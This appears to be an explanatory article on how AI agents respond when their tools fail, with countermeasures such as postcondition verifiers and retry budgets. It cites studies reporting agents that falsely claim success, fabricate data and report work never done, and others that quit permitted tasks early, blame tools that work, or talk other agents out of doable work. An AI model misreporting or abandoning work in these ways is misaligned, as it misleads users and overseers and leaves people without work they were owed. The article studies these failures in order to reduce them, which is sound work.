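# Result checks, retry limits and failure reports for AI agents whose tools fail

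## What can go wrong when an agent's tool fails, and what are the four countermeasures?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, which are programs that do things like read a file, query a database, fetch a web page or send an email. A tool can fail because a server takes too long to answer, a database returns only half of the rows, or a password expires. The agent may then claim work it never did, or drop a task it could have finished. Engineers use four main countermeasures: they check the result of an action, limit how often the agent repeats a failed call, require failure reports in a fixed form, and pass the task to a person.

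### How an agent acts through tools

The model does not run tools itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, describes the process. A developer gives the model a list of tools and the inputs each one takes. The model responds with a structured request, such as the name of an email tool with an address and a text. Other software runs the request and adds the output to the conversation. The model then either makes another request or writes a final answer, which can describe an email as sent even if the tool never sent it.

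The harness is the software around the model. According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), it controls, among other things, which tools the model may call, how results come back, how the system recovers from failures and when a run may stop. The simplest harness runs tool calls until the model stops requesting them, then ends the run. It does not check the model's final message against the state of the world.

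When a tool fails openly, the harness passes an error to the model. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* gives the example of a weather service that is down. The model receives the error text, flagged as an error, and tells the user that it could not get the weather. This case is easy because looking up the weather changes nothing. If the tool was supposed to change something, the error may not show whether the change happened.

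### One message, three possible histories

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) illustrates the problem with a small office task. An agent must create a customer record, set the customer's status to active and send exactly one welcome message. Suppose the first two steps work, but when the agent calls the tool that sends the message, the harness waits ten seconds without a reply and the model receives a timeout error.

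The same error can occur in three different cases. The request may have been lost on the way, so no message was sent. The messaging service may have sent the message but replied too late. Or the request may still be in a queue, and the message will go out in a minute.

A timeout means only that the caller stopped waiting. Amazon Builders' Library's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, a guide to practice inside Amazon, warns that the call may still have had side effects. *Status Codes*, from the developers of gRPC, a widely used framework for calls between programs over a network, says that the error for a missed deadline can be returned even if the operation succeeded. gRPC's developers explain elsewhere that the two ends of a call determine independently whether it succeeded and can reach different conclusions.

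Mansoor and colleagues give the gap a formal shape. Let $S$ be the state of the world before the action, $S'$ the state after it, and $r$ the response that the agent receives. A tool is atomic if the response faithfully encodes the change:

$$r \equiv (S \to S')$$

With an atomic tool, the agent could tell the outcome from the response. The welcome-message tool is not atomic, because the same response $r$ is consistent with several different resulting states $S'$. In the paper's terms, the effect channel is the path by which an action changes the world, and the response channel is the path by which the agent receives a report of that action.

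A tool call can also look successful when it has failed or only partly finished. A service may return a success code after carrying out only part of a compound request. In *Can MCP Clients Decide What to Do After Failure?*, Mehan (2026) examined the error results of MCP, a common standard for connecting models to tools, and describes results whose text reports a failure while the machine-readable part marks no error. A tool that only reads data may return a table that is cut off halfway but looks complete.

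### Faults that clear and faults that stay

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, sort tool faults by what happens when the agent repeats the call. A transient fault, such as a timeout, a network error or a database temporarily locked by another process, may clear. Repeating the call doesn't help with a persistent fault, such as a file the agent has no permission to read or a query that returns damaged rows. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, advises developers to retry transient errors and to fail fast on permanent ones.

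The distinction is less clear than that advice suggests. Amazon's own engineers point out in the Amazon Builders' Library that updates take time to spread through a large system, so a call that fails with a seemingly permanent error can succeed a moment later. A persistent error in one call also doesn't mean the whole task has failed, since an agent that cannot read a file may find the same figures in a database. According to Mehan, a failure may call for a corrected argument, a delay, another tool or a person, besides a repeat of the call.

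In the welcome-message example, the fault counts as transient, so a second attempt has a fair chance of succeeding. But if the first message was sent, a successful retry gives the customer two messages when the task was to send exactly one. An agent therefore has to determine whether a retry is safe as well as whether it is likely to work.

### Why the agent cannot be its own witness

To say how a run ended, someone has to find out how many welcome messages the customer received. That number is the ground truth, the actual outcome established independently of what the agent says. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* also distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation.

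The agent cannot supply the ground truth, because everything it has on the message came from the tool's response. If the response is misleading, the agent's account is likely to repeat the mistake. The agent may also be biased. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) argues that language models, when cornered, tend to give the answer that seems to satisfy the request, whether or not it is true. A tester who relied on the agent's word would record every false success as a success.

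To check the welcome message, a tester would count the entries in the messaging service's own records. Researchers can do this because they build the environment and can inspect it. A company that runs an agent on live services often can't see such records and has to rely on checks that can themselves be wrong.

### Four ways the run can end

| Ending | What the agent does after the timeout | What is true |
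|---|---|---|
| Recovery | Finds no message in the log of sent mail, sends it again, reports the task complete | Exactly one message went out |
| False claim | Reports that it sent the customer one welcome message | No message went out, or two did |
| Unavoidable honest failure | Reports that the call timed out and that it could not establish whether the message left | The messaging service is down and the agent has no log to read |
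| Premature give-up | Gives the same report | The agent could have read a log, or one safe further attempt would have worked |

False claims come in two forms. A false success is a claim that an action or task was complete when it was not. A fabrication is a wrong or unsupported value that the agent presents as tool output, such as a delivery time for a message that has no delivery record.

Suppose an agent reports a message as sent without checking, and the message did in fact go out. The report matches what happened, but *Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a test of how models report failures, would count it as a false success. Under the test's stricter rule, a claim is unsupported if it needs evidence that the model never received. The lucky guess does the customer no harm, but an agent that guesses will be wrong another time, so the stricter rule is a better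 guide to how far to trust the agent.

After a timeout, an agent doesn't know whether its message was sent, and it should report that. Claiming that the message wasn't sent is as unfounded as claiming that it was, and will lead a colleague who believes the claim to send another.

The last two endings in the table can be worded identically, but they differ in what the agent could still have done by permitted means. An agent that refuses to borrow an administrator's login to read the log has not given up prematurely, because using that login was not permitted. To tell the endings apart, a tester has to know whether a permitted way to finish existed, and Kaynar and colleagues design an alternative route into every one of their recovery tasks. Their grading still counts every run that ends with neither a result nor a false one as an honest failure. A high rate of honest failure may therefore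 reflect good conduct or many tasks abandoned too early.

### The four countermeasures

Result checks are meant to catch false success. Before anyone treats the welcome as sent, the agent or the harness tests a postcondition, a statement about the world that must be true if the action has fully taken effect. In this case, the postcondition is that the log holds exactly one welcome message to this customer. The read-only check that tests it is called a verifier, and it can return yes, no or "cannot be determined". Some harnesses require a check, called a completion gate, before a run can end as complete.

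Retries keep the agent from giving up prematurely, because many faults clear if it tries again. When a fault doesn't clear, a limit on retries, called the retry budget, stops the agent from using the whole run on a hopeless call and accumulating side effects. If the messaging service supports idempotency keys, the agent can also attach one to each request. This label lets the server recognise a repeated request and send the message only once.

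A structured failure report changes how the agent writes up what happened. Under the evidence contract that Zhu and colleagues describe, the agent must fill in separate fields for status, evidence, limitation and next action. If the agent claimed that the message went out, the evidence field would contain only a timeout. The format cannot deliver the message, but it is meant to lead the agent to report the failure instead of falsely claiming success.

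Escalation lets a task continue after the agent honestly reports a failure. The agent passes the task, or one decision in it, to a person and explains what it tried. For example, a support worker may be able to check the messaging provider's records, or may decide that a possible second welcome message would do no harm. Escalating too early is a form of premature give-up, because the person ends up doing work that the agent could have finished.

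Engineers disagree about how much to trust measures that rely on the model's own writing. *What makes a harness a harness* ranks polite instructions to the model as the weakest control and prefers ordinary code that compares the agent's claim with the real state. On that view, a verifier deserves more trust than a report format, which the model fills in itself. But verifiers take work to write. Mansoor and colleagues concede that nobody can derive a postcondition from the tool call alone, so someone who understands the task has to write it. A report format works as soon as a developer adds it, even for actions that have no check.

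### Why the two errors pull against each other

An agent that answers every timeout with "I could not confirm that this worked" never makes a false claim, but it is useless because a person has to follow up every time. Zhu and colleagues saw that a model could pass their test for false claims by refusing every blocked request, so they also score whether the response is useful. Mehan has the same problem. Stopping is a safe response to each of the failures he examined, so a safety score is little evidence that any work gets done.

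Suppose 100 runs reach the timeout, and the message was sent in only 70 of them. An agent that always reports success never gives up, but it makes 30 false claims. An agent that always reports failure makes no false claims, but it leaves someone else to follow up on all 100 customers, 70 of whom already have their message. If the errors differed a little from run to run, an agent could report success only when it looked likely. A higher threshold for reporting success would then mean fewer false claims but more give-ups.

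With access to the log, the agent can confirm the 70 and send the missing 30, which makes both errors less likely. A measure that only makes an agent more cautious reduces one error but increases the other, whereas new evidence or a new way to finish the task can reduce both. But a check can also do harm, for example if the log runs a few minutes behind. The verifier will then report a sent message as missing, and the agent will either send it again or stop as if the work were unfinished.

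The two errors differ in how much harm they do. Kaynar and colleagues argue that people who later rely on the agent's work can recover from an open failure but not from a silent fabrication, since nobody knows to look for it. That is a good reason for caution where a mistake is expensive, as with a payment. It is a weaker reason for a welcome message, because the worst outcome is that a customer gets no message or gets it twice, and every needless failure report makes a person do the agent's job.

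## What do agents do when a tool fails and nothing guards against it?

Kaynar and colleagues tested four agents by breaking one tool call per run and giving them no help with the failure. The agents reached the right answer in 45.6% of the runs. In 17.3% they presented a wrong or unsupported answer as fact, and in the remaining 37.1% they reported a failure or gave no result. An agent was much more likely to mislead its user when the broken tool returned half a table than when it returned an error.

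### A test with deliberately broken tools

The test environment, RetryRealistic, uses working tools instead of scripted replies. Agents read files on an operating system, query small databases, fetch data from a web server on the same machine and run a restricted set of commands. If the agent lacks permission to read a file, the operating system itself denies access. The researchers know the correct answer to every task in advance.

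Each of the 30 tasks requires a minimum number of tool calls, ranging from two to seven depending on the task. When the agent makes one particular call, the software makes it fail in one of nine ways. Timeouts, network errors and locked databases are transient, and each retry has a 50% chance of working. The other six faults persist however often the agent retries: denied permission, a required login, a missing item, damaged output, partial data and a program that ends with an error. The agent then has 20 steps to find another route or report that the data is unavailable.

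Kaynar and colleagues ran every task three times with each fault that applied to it, for 525 faulted runs per agent and 2,100 in total. Claude Opus 5.5, which had no other role in the experiment, graded each final answer against the known correct answer. Two other models graded the same runs and agreed on 94% of them. When they sorted a sample of runs by behaviour, such as looping or drifting from the goal, they agreed on only 67%, so the paper reports outcomes instead.

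| Agent | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure | Fabrications as a share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9% | 25.9% | 55.2% | 32% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0% | 18.7% | 48.4% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 5.5% | 26.9% | 17% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 19.0% | 18.1% | 51% |
| All four | 45.6% | 17.3% | 37.1% | 32% |

DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered from faults about equally often, but Haiku fabricated more than three times as often, a difference that success rates alone don't show. When Haiku failed, it was about as likely to assert a wrong answer as to admit the problem.

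Some features of the test make its figures hard to interpret. They include 118 runs in which no fault occurred because the agent never made the call that was due to fail. The grader also recorded an honest failure when an agent said only that it had saved its results to a file, even if the file was correct. The published tables cover only faulted runs, so they don't separate fabrications caused by a fault from mistakes a weak model would have made anyway. None of the four agents was a leading model by November 2026, when the paper appeared.

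### Partial data and refused access

| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Damaged output | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Network error | 58.3% | 13.9% | 27.8% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Program ends with an error | 55.6% | 11.1% | 33.3% |
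| Not found | 58.6% | 11.1% | 30.3% |
| Database locked | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

With the partial-data fault, the tool returns an incomplete result and no error. One agent received only half of the rows, added them correctly, and reported the $32,000 sum as the total revenue across all rows. The true total was $48,750.

When agents were denied permission, most outcomes were honest failures. The agents almost never finished these tasks, and Kaynar and colleagues call such denials nearly unrecoverable. The 78.1% figure therefore partly reflects how hard the runs were.

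The paper concludes that the type of fault matters more than the model. It calculates that the fault accounts for 6.1% of the variation in whether a run ends in fabrication and the model for 3.8%, so most of the variation comes from something else. Much of the fault's effect also comes from one fault, partial data. Fabrication rates for the other eight faults lie between 6.1% and 16.4%, a narrower range than the rates for the four models. Like partial data, damaged output is misleading, but it led to scarcely more fabrication than denied permission did.

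The evidence better supports the narrower conclusion that incomplete results are unusually dangerous. They were the worst fault for every agent. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 27.2% of its partial-data runs, which account for about 22 of its 29 fabrications. The pooled rate of 38.3% may even be too low, because it includes 84 runs, out of 307 with this fault, in which the fault changed nothing. For example, the tool had returned a single row, so there was nothing to cut.

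### How agents take in bad data

Kaynar and colleagues propose that agents fabricate through "silent ingestion", in which an agent accepts faulty data the first time it receives it, doesn't retry or flag a problem, and builds its answer on that data. In this account, fabrication doesn't require the agent to have repeated a failing call many times or to be running out of steps.

Their best evidence comes from an experiment that changed only the returned content. They took 27 tasks that depend on retrieved data and broke the same call in each. The call returned either a misleading partial result, a valid but empty result, or a message that the data was unavailable.

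| What the call returned | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial result | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| Empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| Message that the data was unavailable | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

The researchers varied only what the tool returned, so this very likely caused the differences. The rate of honest failure hardly changed, but partial data turned runs that would have succeeded into fabrications. An agent that received a plain refusal, unlike one that received a plausible half-answer, had a reason to look elsewhere, and it often found the answer by the alternative route. A tool that fails openly is therefore better for both honesty and the success rate than one that returns partial data.

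The effect differs a lot between models. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated answers in 25% of runs with partial data and in none with a refusal, where the tool clearly returned nothing. Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model, fabricated answers in 37% of runs with partial data and 33% with a refusal, so silent ingestion explains little of its behaviour.

The paper also counts how often agents in runs with persistent faults retried a call that had visibly failed. Of the 1,322 runs with no retry or one retry, 20.7% ended in fabrication. The rate was 11.9% in the 84 runs with two retries and 7.0% in the 129 runs with three or more. Fabrication was less common in runs with more retries, the opposite of the pattern expected if the pressure of repeated failure caused it.

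This correlation is weak evidence that retrying keeps agents honest, because nobody assigned the number of retries. The paper also doesn't count a partial result as a visible failure, since it comes back without an error. Runs with this fault, which led to fabrication most often, therefore fall mostly into the low-retry group. Agents that retried three times or more also got the right answer in only 10.9% of runs, compared with 45.1% for agents that retried at most once.

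A second count avoids part of this problem. In runs with partial or damaged data, Kaynar and colleagues counted how often the agent repeated the affected call, whether or not the failure was visible. In 554 of 609 runs it did so at most once, and 27.8% of those runs ended in fabrication. That fits the idea that agents don't notice the fault. The other 55 runs are too few to show whether repeating the call helps, and in this environment a repeat returns the same bad data, so an agent that suspected the data would have needed a different source.

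Written reasoning seems to help agents notice when a tool has failed. Kaynar and colleagues reran the test with chain-of-thought removed, so the agents called tools without first writing out their reasoning. The share of correct answers stayed at 45.5%, but fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, and with partial data it rose from 38% to 52%. Since the agents succeeded just as often, the additional fabrications must have replaced cases where they had admitted that they had no answer.

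Kaynar and colleagues suggest that an agent that reasons in writing has a chance to note that a result looks incomplete before using it. Their experiment can't show that this step makes the difference, but another of their results supports this explanation. Adding an instruction never to fabricate reduced fabrication overall but did not help with partial data, where an agent may not know that anything is missing.

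### Reporting work that was never done

Most of the wrong answers in RetryRealistic are wrong values. An agent that changes records can also tell a customer that it has issued a refund when it hasn't. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measures how common such false successes are in 9,876 runs of tau2-bench, in which agents from eight model families serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecom company. After each run, a program compares the final state of the database with the state the task required.

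The agents in this test failed without anyone deliberately breaking their tools, so the figures measure how agents report failure in general, not how they respond to a particular fault.

Advani classed 36% of the 1,730 failed runs as false successes, in which the agent told the customer that the job was complete but the database showed otherwise. Another 44% were honest failures, and the rest were ambiguous. False successes made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 48% in the retail tasks, but only 3% in telecom. Most runs succeeded, so false successes made up about one in ten of all airline and retail runs.

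Advani counted a failed run as a false success if its closing message contained a listed phrase, such as "successfully" or "has been", and did not admit failure. A person who checked 200 of the labels agreed with 91.5% of them. But the phrases can also match a true statement. If an agent cancels the right booking, refunds the wrong amount and then writes that the booking has been cancelled, the run counts as a false success. Some of the false successes may therefore be partly finished jobs that the agent described too favourably.

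The share of failures that were false successes varied even more between models than between industries. It was 13% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, 30–35% for the two Claude models, roughly 40–50% for the Gemini models and GLM-5, and 79% for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

The Qwen result seems to conflict with the finding that written reasoning protects against fabrication. In the reasoning Advani read, the model argued that the action should have worked, then announced success without checking whether it had. But this is one model, and it differs from the others in many ways besides its reasoning. Kaynar and colleagues compared the same four agents with and without reasoning, which is a much better test of its effect. The two results are compatible if reasoning gives an agent a chance to spot a problem, but some models use it to argue that there isn't one.

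#### Why telecom was different

In the airline and retail tasks, only the agent can change the records. In telecom, the simulated customer can also act on the system and see its state, so when an agent says a phone is working again, the customer can check. This could explain the low rate of false success if the customer either catches false claims or supplies the evidence that prevents them.

Advani presents this as an observation, not a demonstrated cause, because only one of the three industries works this way and it produced just 15 false successes. Telecom tasks also differ in content, since the agent troubleshoots a device instead of processing refunds. The list of phrases may fit these tasks less well, because it contains many words for bookings, orders and refunds and could miss a message that says only that the internet connection is back. Missed messages can't easily explain the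 whole gap, though. Even if every ambiguous telecom failure were really a false success, the share would rise to about 21%, less than half the airline figure.

A higher figure in the same paper, 75.8%, comes from AppWorld, a test in which agents use simulated personal apps such as email and payments. The agents ran on older models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, so the figure is of historical interest. It also covers only failed runs in which the agent recorded a verdict on its own work. Advani left out two agent designs that recorded "success" every time they finished and never recorded a failure.

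### Stopping after a single error

In other runs, an agent reports a fault truthfully and stops, even though the next step was available. *ComplexMCP* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes this behavior in a test with 47 tasks and more than 300 tools. About half of the tools belong to seven simulated apps, including ones for chat, shopping, flights and stock trading. The rest do self-contained jobs such as converting units. The test software makes some calls fail at random, as a real network might.

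In one task, the user asks the agent to like a contact's latest post. GPT-5.1 found the contact and the post, but the call to like it returned a network error with a request to try again. The agent told the user that a network issue had prevented the action and ended the run. Its report was true, but the toolset included a tool for speeding up the network. In the reference solution, the agent calls that tool, retries the like and succeeds.

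Li and colleagues call it strategic defeatism when a model treats a temporary fault as permanent and writes a polite explanation of why it can't go on. They single out GPT-5.1, which completed 19% of the tasks. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, completed 55%, and three human volunteers averaged 94%. The volunteers made about ten valid tool calls per task, while GPT-5.1 made fewer than three. GPT-5.1 also made the fewest unintended changes of any model, as one would expect given how little it did.

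Quitting after errors probably explains only part of that score. GPT-5.1 averaged 0.31 failed calls per task. If that count includes network errors, at most about a third of its tasks had one, yet it failed four tasks in five, so it must have failed many tasks in which every tool worked. The diagnosis of defeatism comes from reading transcripts, and the test had no version without random errors to show how much they lowered the score.

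In the same transcripts, Li and colleagues found the opposite fault, which is that models often assume they are starting from a clean state. An agent asked to buy something may add it to the shopping cart and check out without looking at what the cart already holds. Every tool call succeeds, but the agent also buys a banana that somebody left there earlier.

### Months of work on real websites

Tests last minutes, but agents in the AI Village, a project of the research group AI Digest, have worked for months with their own computers, internet access and a shared group chat. The project began with four agents working two hours a day and grew to 27 agents working eight hours a day. They pursue open-ended goals such as raising money for charity or designing a game.

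The Village shows what agents do when they run into problems on real websites, but it can't show how often they do it or why. It has no comparison group, the agents influence one another, and the people who write about it pick out striking episodes. Many of those episodes involve models that newer ones have since replaced.

*What Do We Tell the Humans?* (Tekofsky, November 2025) describes several agents that claimed work they hadn't done. Claude Sonnet 3.7 reported that it had sent outreach emails and set up an Instagram page for its online shop. A fan wrote to tell it that none of this had happened. Claude Opus 4 built a web page with no working functions, tried to test it, gave up and reported success. OpenAI's o3 often invented placeholder data when it couldn't find real data. Tekofsky suspects that o3 later forgot that the data was invented, because the agents regularly condense their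 notes.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro instead pressed the wrong buttons, concluded that the website was faulty and gave up. It was doing very well in a simple game but quit because the screen wouldn't scroll, when there was nothing further to scroll to. Tekofsky still judged it the most honest agent in the Village up to that point, but remarked that its honesty didn't always help it.

*The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro*, by Kozobarich and Horwitz, two regular viewers with no ties to the project, describes later examples of the same habit. In one, Gemini led the other agents through a week of debugging in which they documented 26 supposed bugs. The Village's director then told them that the trouble was mainly user error. In another, Gemini withdrew on the last day of a chess tournament over what it called game-breaking bugs, although the staff had suggested that it try workarounds.

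AI Digest's profile *Gemini 2.5 Pro* reports that the agent blames its tools before it checks them and retracts only when someone shows it the logs. It was still doing this in November 2026, after more than 2,000 hours of activity. It filed test reports calling a site's search and filters "completely broken", then conceded that its method was flawed. Twice it reported that all of its code repositories had vanished, when it had misread the output of a command that lists them. Some of its problems with text entry and the browser were real. Another AI model wrote the profile, which carries a warning that it may contain inaccuracies.

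An agent may write "the search is broken, so I could not finish" when the search works. This report sounds candid and would probably count as an honest failure under RetryRealistic's grading, but it would lead an engineer to try to repair a working tool and leave the agent's own mistake uncorrected.

A wrong report can also stop other agents from trying. Kozobarich and Horwitz saw Gemini persuade Claude agents, which had been steady workers, that the platform was broken, so the Claude agents dropped tasks they could have done. Kozobarich and Horwitz call their account far from rigorous, and it doesn't measure how much work was lost.

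Such errors last when they enter an agent's memory. Kozobarich, in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, explains that an agent in the Village has to update its notes after 40 actions and starts its next session from them. When the notes grow too long, the agent summarises them, and may turn a doubtful finding into a statement that it has resolved or verified the matter. An agent can often catch the mistake within a session by checking its action log, but after several rounds of summaries only the conclusion remains.

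Kozobarich also describes an agent that stopped early when the faults were real. After a series of short sessions with technical breakdowns, in which it repeatedly promised to make progress this time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 quit 80 minutes before the end of the day's run. The Village added an automatic reminder for idle agents, and Sonnet 4.5 returned to work only after several reminders.

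## How does an agent check that an action took effect?

An agent, or the harness around it, reads the state of the world after the action and compares it with a condition that someone wrote beforehand. The accuracy of this check depends on what the condition covers and when the state is read. In one test on a live storage service, agents falsely reported success in 21 of 56 runs, even though they had looked at the service first in 20 of those 21.

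### Where the idea comes from

Programmers have worked with such conditions since the 1960s. Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), introduced this notation:

$$P\,\{Q\}\,R$$

Hoare's notation $P\{Q\}R$ means that if the statement $P$ is true before the program $Q$ starts, the statement $R$ will be true when $Q$ finishes. $P$ is the precondition and $R$ the postcondition. One of Hoare's examples is a program that divides $x$ by $y$ through repeated subtraction. Whatever the inputs, its postcondition is that the remainder $r$ is smaller than $y$ and that $x = r + y \times q$, where $q$ is the quotient.

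Hoare wanted to prove the postcondition $R$ from the text of the program. An agent usually can't do that, because it can't read the code of the messaging service it calls. The notation also covers only programs that finish, and after a timeout the agent doesn't know whether the program finished. The agent can still use $R$, but it has to check the service after the call to see whether $R$ holds.

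*Applying "Design by Contract"* (Meyer, 1992) offers guidelines for making software more reliable. Design by contract makes a specific part of the program responsible for each condition. Eiffel Software's introduction to the method, *Building bug-free O-O software*, gives the example of a routine that adds an entry to a table of limited size. The caller must make sure that the table has room and that the entry has a key. The routine must then store the entry under that key. If the caller met both conditions and the entry is missing, the routine is at fault.

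A postcondition can also determine what a program does next. *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance* (Randell, 1978) describes the recovery block, a technique meant to help programs cope with mistakes in their own design as well as hardware faults. The program runs a routine and applies an acceptance test to the result. For a square root, the test might square the answer and compare it with the original number. If the result fails, the program returns to its earlier state and tries a different routine. An agent often can't return to an earlier state, because some actions, such as sending a welcome message, can't be undone.

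Saltzer, Reed and Clark, in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (1984), argue that only the application at the two ends of a communication system can fully guarantee a function such as reliable delivery. When a program copies a file from one computer to another, the network may lose data, the software may copy it wrongly, and, as they point out, either computer may crash after doing an unknown amount of the work, perhaps all of it. Checks on the separate steps can save time by catching errors early, but the application still has to compare the finished copy with the original.

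### Writing the condition

Mansoor and colleagues apply the idea to tool calls. They define the postcondition as a function $C$ of $S'$, the state of the world after the action:

$$C(S') = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if every expected effect is fully and correctly present in } S' \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This formula does not include the tool's response. The action succeeded if the condition holds and failed if it doesn't, whether the tool returned an error or a success message.

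For the task in which an agent activates a customer and sends one welcome message, they write a condition with two parts, joined by the symbol $\land$ for "and":

$$C(S') = [\text{status is active}] \land [\text{activation time is present}]$$

This condition leaves out the welcome message. An agent that sent no message, or five, would pass. A complete version needs a third part, where $n$ is the number of welcome messages to this customer in the log of sent mail:

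$$C(S') = [\text{status is active}] \land [\text{activation time is present}] \land [n = 1]$$

Writing $n \geq 1$ instead would accept duplicate messages. The verifier's author also has to establish Hoare's precondition, here that $n$ was 0 at the start, because a welcome message left in the log by an earlier run would make $n = 1$ true before the agent had done anything.

The second task is to record an invoice. Suppose the invoice is for 480 dollars, and the database creates a row with the invoice number but fails before it stores the amount. A verifier that asks only whether a row exists will pass this half-written record. Mansoor and colleagues therefore compare the contents of the row with the action $a$ that the agent requested:

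$$C(S') = [\text{row exists}] \land [\text{row.id} = a.\text{id}] \land [\text{row.amount} = a.\text{amount}]$$

The half-written row fails the last part of this formula. But the task also requires a separate record with the status "recorded", which the formula doesn't mention. Mansoor and colleagues warn that a verifier has to cover every expected effect, but both of their printed formulas omit one, so complete postconditions are evidently hard to write even for people focused on the problem.

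### Why a verifier needs a third answer

The verifiers that Mansoor and colleagues describe can return "unknown" as well as "yes" or "no", because a verifier can't always determine whether a postcondition is true. For example, the log of sent mail may be unavailable. If the verifier could only return "yes" or "no", a wrong "yes" would produce a false success, and a wrong "no" might lead the agent to send the message again.

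Service-level agreements, which set measurable targets for a service, such as how often it must be available, use the same three answers. *When the Consumer Is an Agent* (Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski, 2026) borrows them from a standard for such agreements, which calls them Fulfilled, Violated and NotDetermined. The paper's system never counts a failed reading as evidence of success.

A verifier must also be read-only. An agent may have to check several times, which is safe only if checking changes nothing. Sending the customer a test message to see whether the mail service works would violate this requirement. Hoare's rules likewise assume that evaluating a condition has no side effects.

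Even a verifier that only reads can give the wrong answer if it reads too early. Many online services keep several copies of their data, and an update reaches some copies later than others. If the verifier reads a copy of the mail log that doesn't have the newest entry yet, it returns "false", just as it would if the service had never sent the message. The third answer, "unknown", prevents this error only if the verifier's author knew about the delay and made the verifier return "unknown" until enough time had passed.

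Orzechowski and colleagues measured how much the timing matters on Onedata, a live service that joins independently run storage sites and takes time to pass changes between them. They asked agents to copy a file to another site, and the copy eventually arrived in 37 of the 56 runs without a deliberate fault.

| Seconds after the start | Copies that arrived later than this |
|---|---|
| 10 | 37 |
| 20 | 22 |
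| 25 | 13 |
| 30 | 4 |
| 35 | 2 |
| 40 | 1 |

A single check after 10 seconds would have reported all 37 as missing, and a check after 20 seconds would still have been wrong about more than half of them. Timing began before the agent started, so the delay includes the agent's working time.

### What agents look at before they report success

Agents that check their own work often check too little. *DevicesWorld* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested five agent systems on tasks spread across phones, desktop computers and a simulated smart home. An agent might have to read a policy from a file on one computer, change a heater setting and leave a note on a phone. The best system completed 12.5% of the tasks. In 58.3% of the failed runs, the agent declared the task complete.

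In 45.1% of those false declarations, the required file, record or device setting existed but was wrong. For example, a spreadsheet lacked some of its fields, or a scheduled task was incomplete. Li, Geng and colleagues conclude from the transcripts that agents often check only that a file exists, that a command returned successfully or that a scheduled task is there. The invoice mistake is similar, since the row exists but nobody checks the amount. They don't report how many of these weak checks they found, so it is unclear how many false declarations a better check would have prevented.

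Other agents clicked "save" or "send" and declared the task complete without looking at the result. This was the main fault in 19.7% of the false declarations by GPT-5.5, the highest share among the five systems.

In the storage experiment, Orzechowski and colleagues ran seven models eight times each, including two Claude models and several open-weight models. They asked the agent to copy a file to a named site and confirm that it had arrived, and gave it tools for inspecting the site. The copy had to be there within 30 seconds. In 23 of the 56 runs it was not, and in 21 of those the agent reported success anyway.

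| What the agent read before its false report | Runs |
|---|---|
| The target site, which did not hold the file | 6 |
| A notice that the service had accepted the transfer job | 5 |
| A real copy, which arrived after the deadline | 5 |
| The total size of the folder, which it mistook for the file | 4 |
| Nothing | 1 |

The agent relied on the wrong evidence in nine of these runs and ignored the right evidence in six. A better verifier won't help if the agent can overrule its result. The five late copies count as false successes only because they missed the deadline, and a user who didn't mind waiting would call those reports true. The classification is also not fully consistent, since the study elsewhere counts only four late arrivals in the same runs.

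The agents did much better when they knew the exact condition. In a separate comparison on a single day, 56 runs used the original prompt. A second group used a prompt that also named the target, the condition and the deadline, and told the agent to keep checking until it succeeded or ran out of time. The number of runs that missed the deadline fell from 23 to eight. The number in which the agent sent the file to the wrong place fell from ten to zero, and the number in which it forgot to start the transfer fell from 11 to five.

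False reports fell from 23 to six, mostly because the agents failed less often and so had fewer failures to misreport. When an agent that had been told the condition did fail, it still claimed success in six cases out of eight. Stating the condition clearly takes little effort and seems well worth doing, but it didn't make the agents reliable at judging their own runs.

### Checking until a deadline

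Orzechowski and colleagues then used an ordinary program outside the agent's session, rather than the agent, to decide whether the copy had succeeded. This verifier reads the target site every three seconds until the deadline and accepts the copy if its size matches the original's. It doesn't receive the agent's report or send the agent its readings. In a second task, the agent had to delete a file from every site, and the verifier checked that the file's path was gone and that no site still held any of its data.

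They compared this method with four others on the records of the same runs. They also added 56 runs in which they delayed the transfer by 35 seconds, so every copy missed the deadline. The service usually gave no error or alarm in these runs.

| Basis for accepting a run as complete | Failed copies accepted (of 23) | Finished copies not accepted (of 33) | Delayed copies accepted (of 56) | Failed deletions accepted (of 16) |
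|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own report | 21 | 9 | 37 | 12 |
| No error or alarm from the service | 14 | 1 | 47 | 11 |
| Another model's reading of the transcript | 0 | 20 | 1 | 0 |
| One reading of the state when the agent reports | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Readings until the deadline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros in the last row are true by definition because the study uses this method to decide which runs succeeded, so they are not evidence that the method is accurate. The table shows how far the other four methods differ from it.

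The agents sometimes reported that the copy had arrived in time when it had not, and in nine runs it arrived in time but the agent never reported it. Error monitoring did worst under the delay, because in 47 of the 56 runs no call failed and no alarm went off.

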